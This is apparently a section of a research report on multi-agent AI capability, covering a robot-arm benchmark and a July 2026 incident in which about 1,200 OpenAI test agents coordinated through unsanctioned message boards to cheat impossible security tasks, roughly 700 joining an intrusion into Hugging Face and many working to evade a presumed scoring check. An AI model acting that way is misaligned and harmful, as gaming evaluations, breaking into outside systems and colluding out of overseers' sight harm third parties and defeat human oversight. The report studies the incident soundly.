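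Most of this evidence comes from question answering or short tasks, and the models in the controlled tests date from 2025 or earlier. *RoboTeam* (2026) has a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, control teams of robot arms for up to 24 hours per task. A lone agent and three kinds of group each completed between 27 and 29 tasks, so they were about equally able given enough time. The groups were much faster, taking less than half as long on the median task that both completed. With a six-hour limit, the groups completed 22 or 23 tasks and the lone agent completed 14. Working in groups can therefore make agents look more capable under a deadline, and the difference is real for a user who has one. However, two of the groups used 1.7 and 1.9 times as many tokens as the group that used the fewest.

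### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of agents did something far more consequential than anything in these experiments, which had at most a handful of agents working together and give little reason to expect much from larger groups. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a test of computer-security skills. Each was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and many of the agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, examines what happened next.

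One agent set up the main message board on 8 July, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test scored them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to replace credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

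These agents coordinated much more closely than any on Moltbook, where most posts got no answer. One agent took on organising the others and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had worked on something that traced back to this organiser. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. The agents also developed rules for claiming work and for telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

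The work suited a large group because agents could try many ideas at the same time, most failures did little harm to the others, and one success would have helped every agent with an impossible task. In that respect it was more like the financial analysis than the crafting. The agents also had a common goal, which Moltbook's agents lacked.

Even so, the group made the same kind of mistake as the village did with its contact list, so a group can evidently do serious damage without good judgement. Hundreds of agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and for days they put much of their effort into getting around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built it.

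The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them admitting that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The exact numbers may be wrong, but the main facts don't depend on them because the victim independently confirmed the break-in.

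### Why the incident does not measure a year's progress

The incident shows that groups of agents can do more than put on a show. We can't infer from it how much agents had improved since 2025, because nobody had given earlier agents the same impossible tasks, the same way to communicate and as much computing power.

Group size could explain part of the difference, because behaviour too rare to notice in small groups could appear in a large one without any change in the agents. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start such a message board. The chance that at least one does is 95% among 30,000 agents, but 0.04% in a village of four. Once the board exists, joining it is much easier than starting it.

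The models were also unusual. Redwood Research, whose researcher Ryan Greenblatt took part in the investigation, says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Another model involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so they may have learned some of their skill at working together there.

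*AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, written by the village's organisers, argues that many of the dynamics had been visible for quite a while in the AI Village, which had 27 agents by the time they wrote it. If so, the tendency to share ideas and follow each other's lead is older than the models involved in the attack. The newer models may have added the technical skill and persistence to act on it. To find out how much they added, researchers would have to run equal numbers of agents from early 2025 and from 2026 in a sealed copy of the same test and compare how far each group got.
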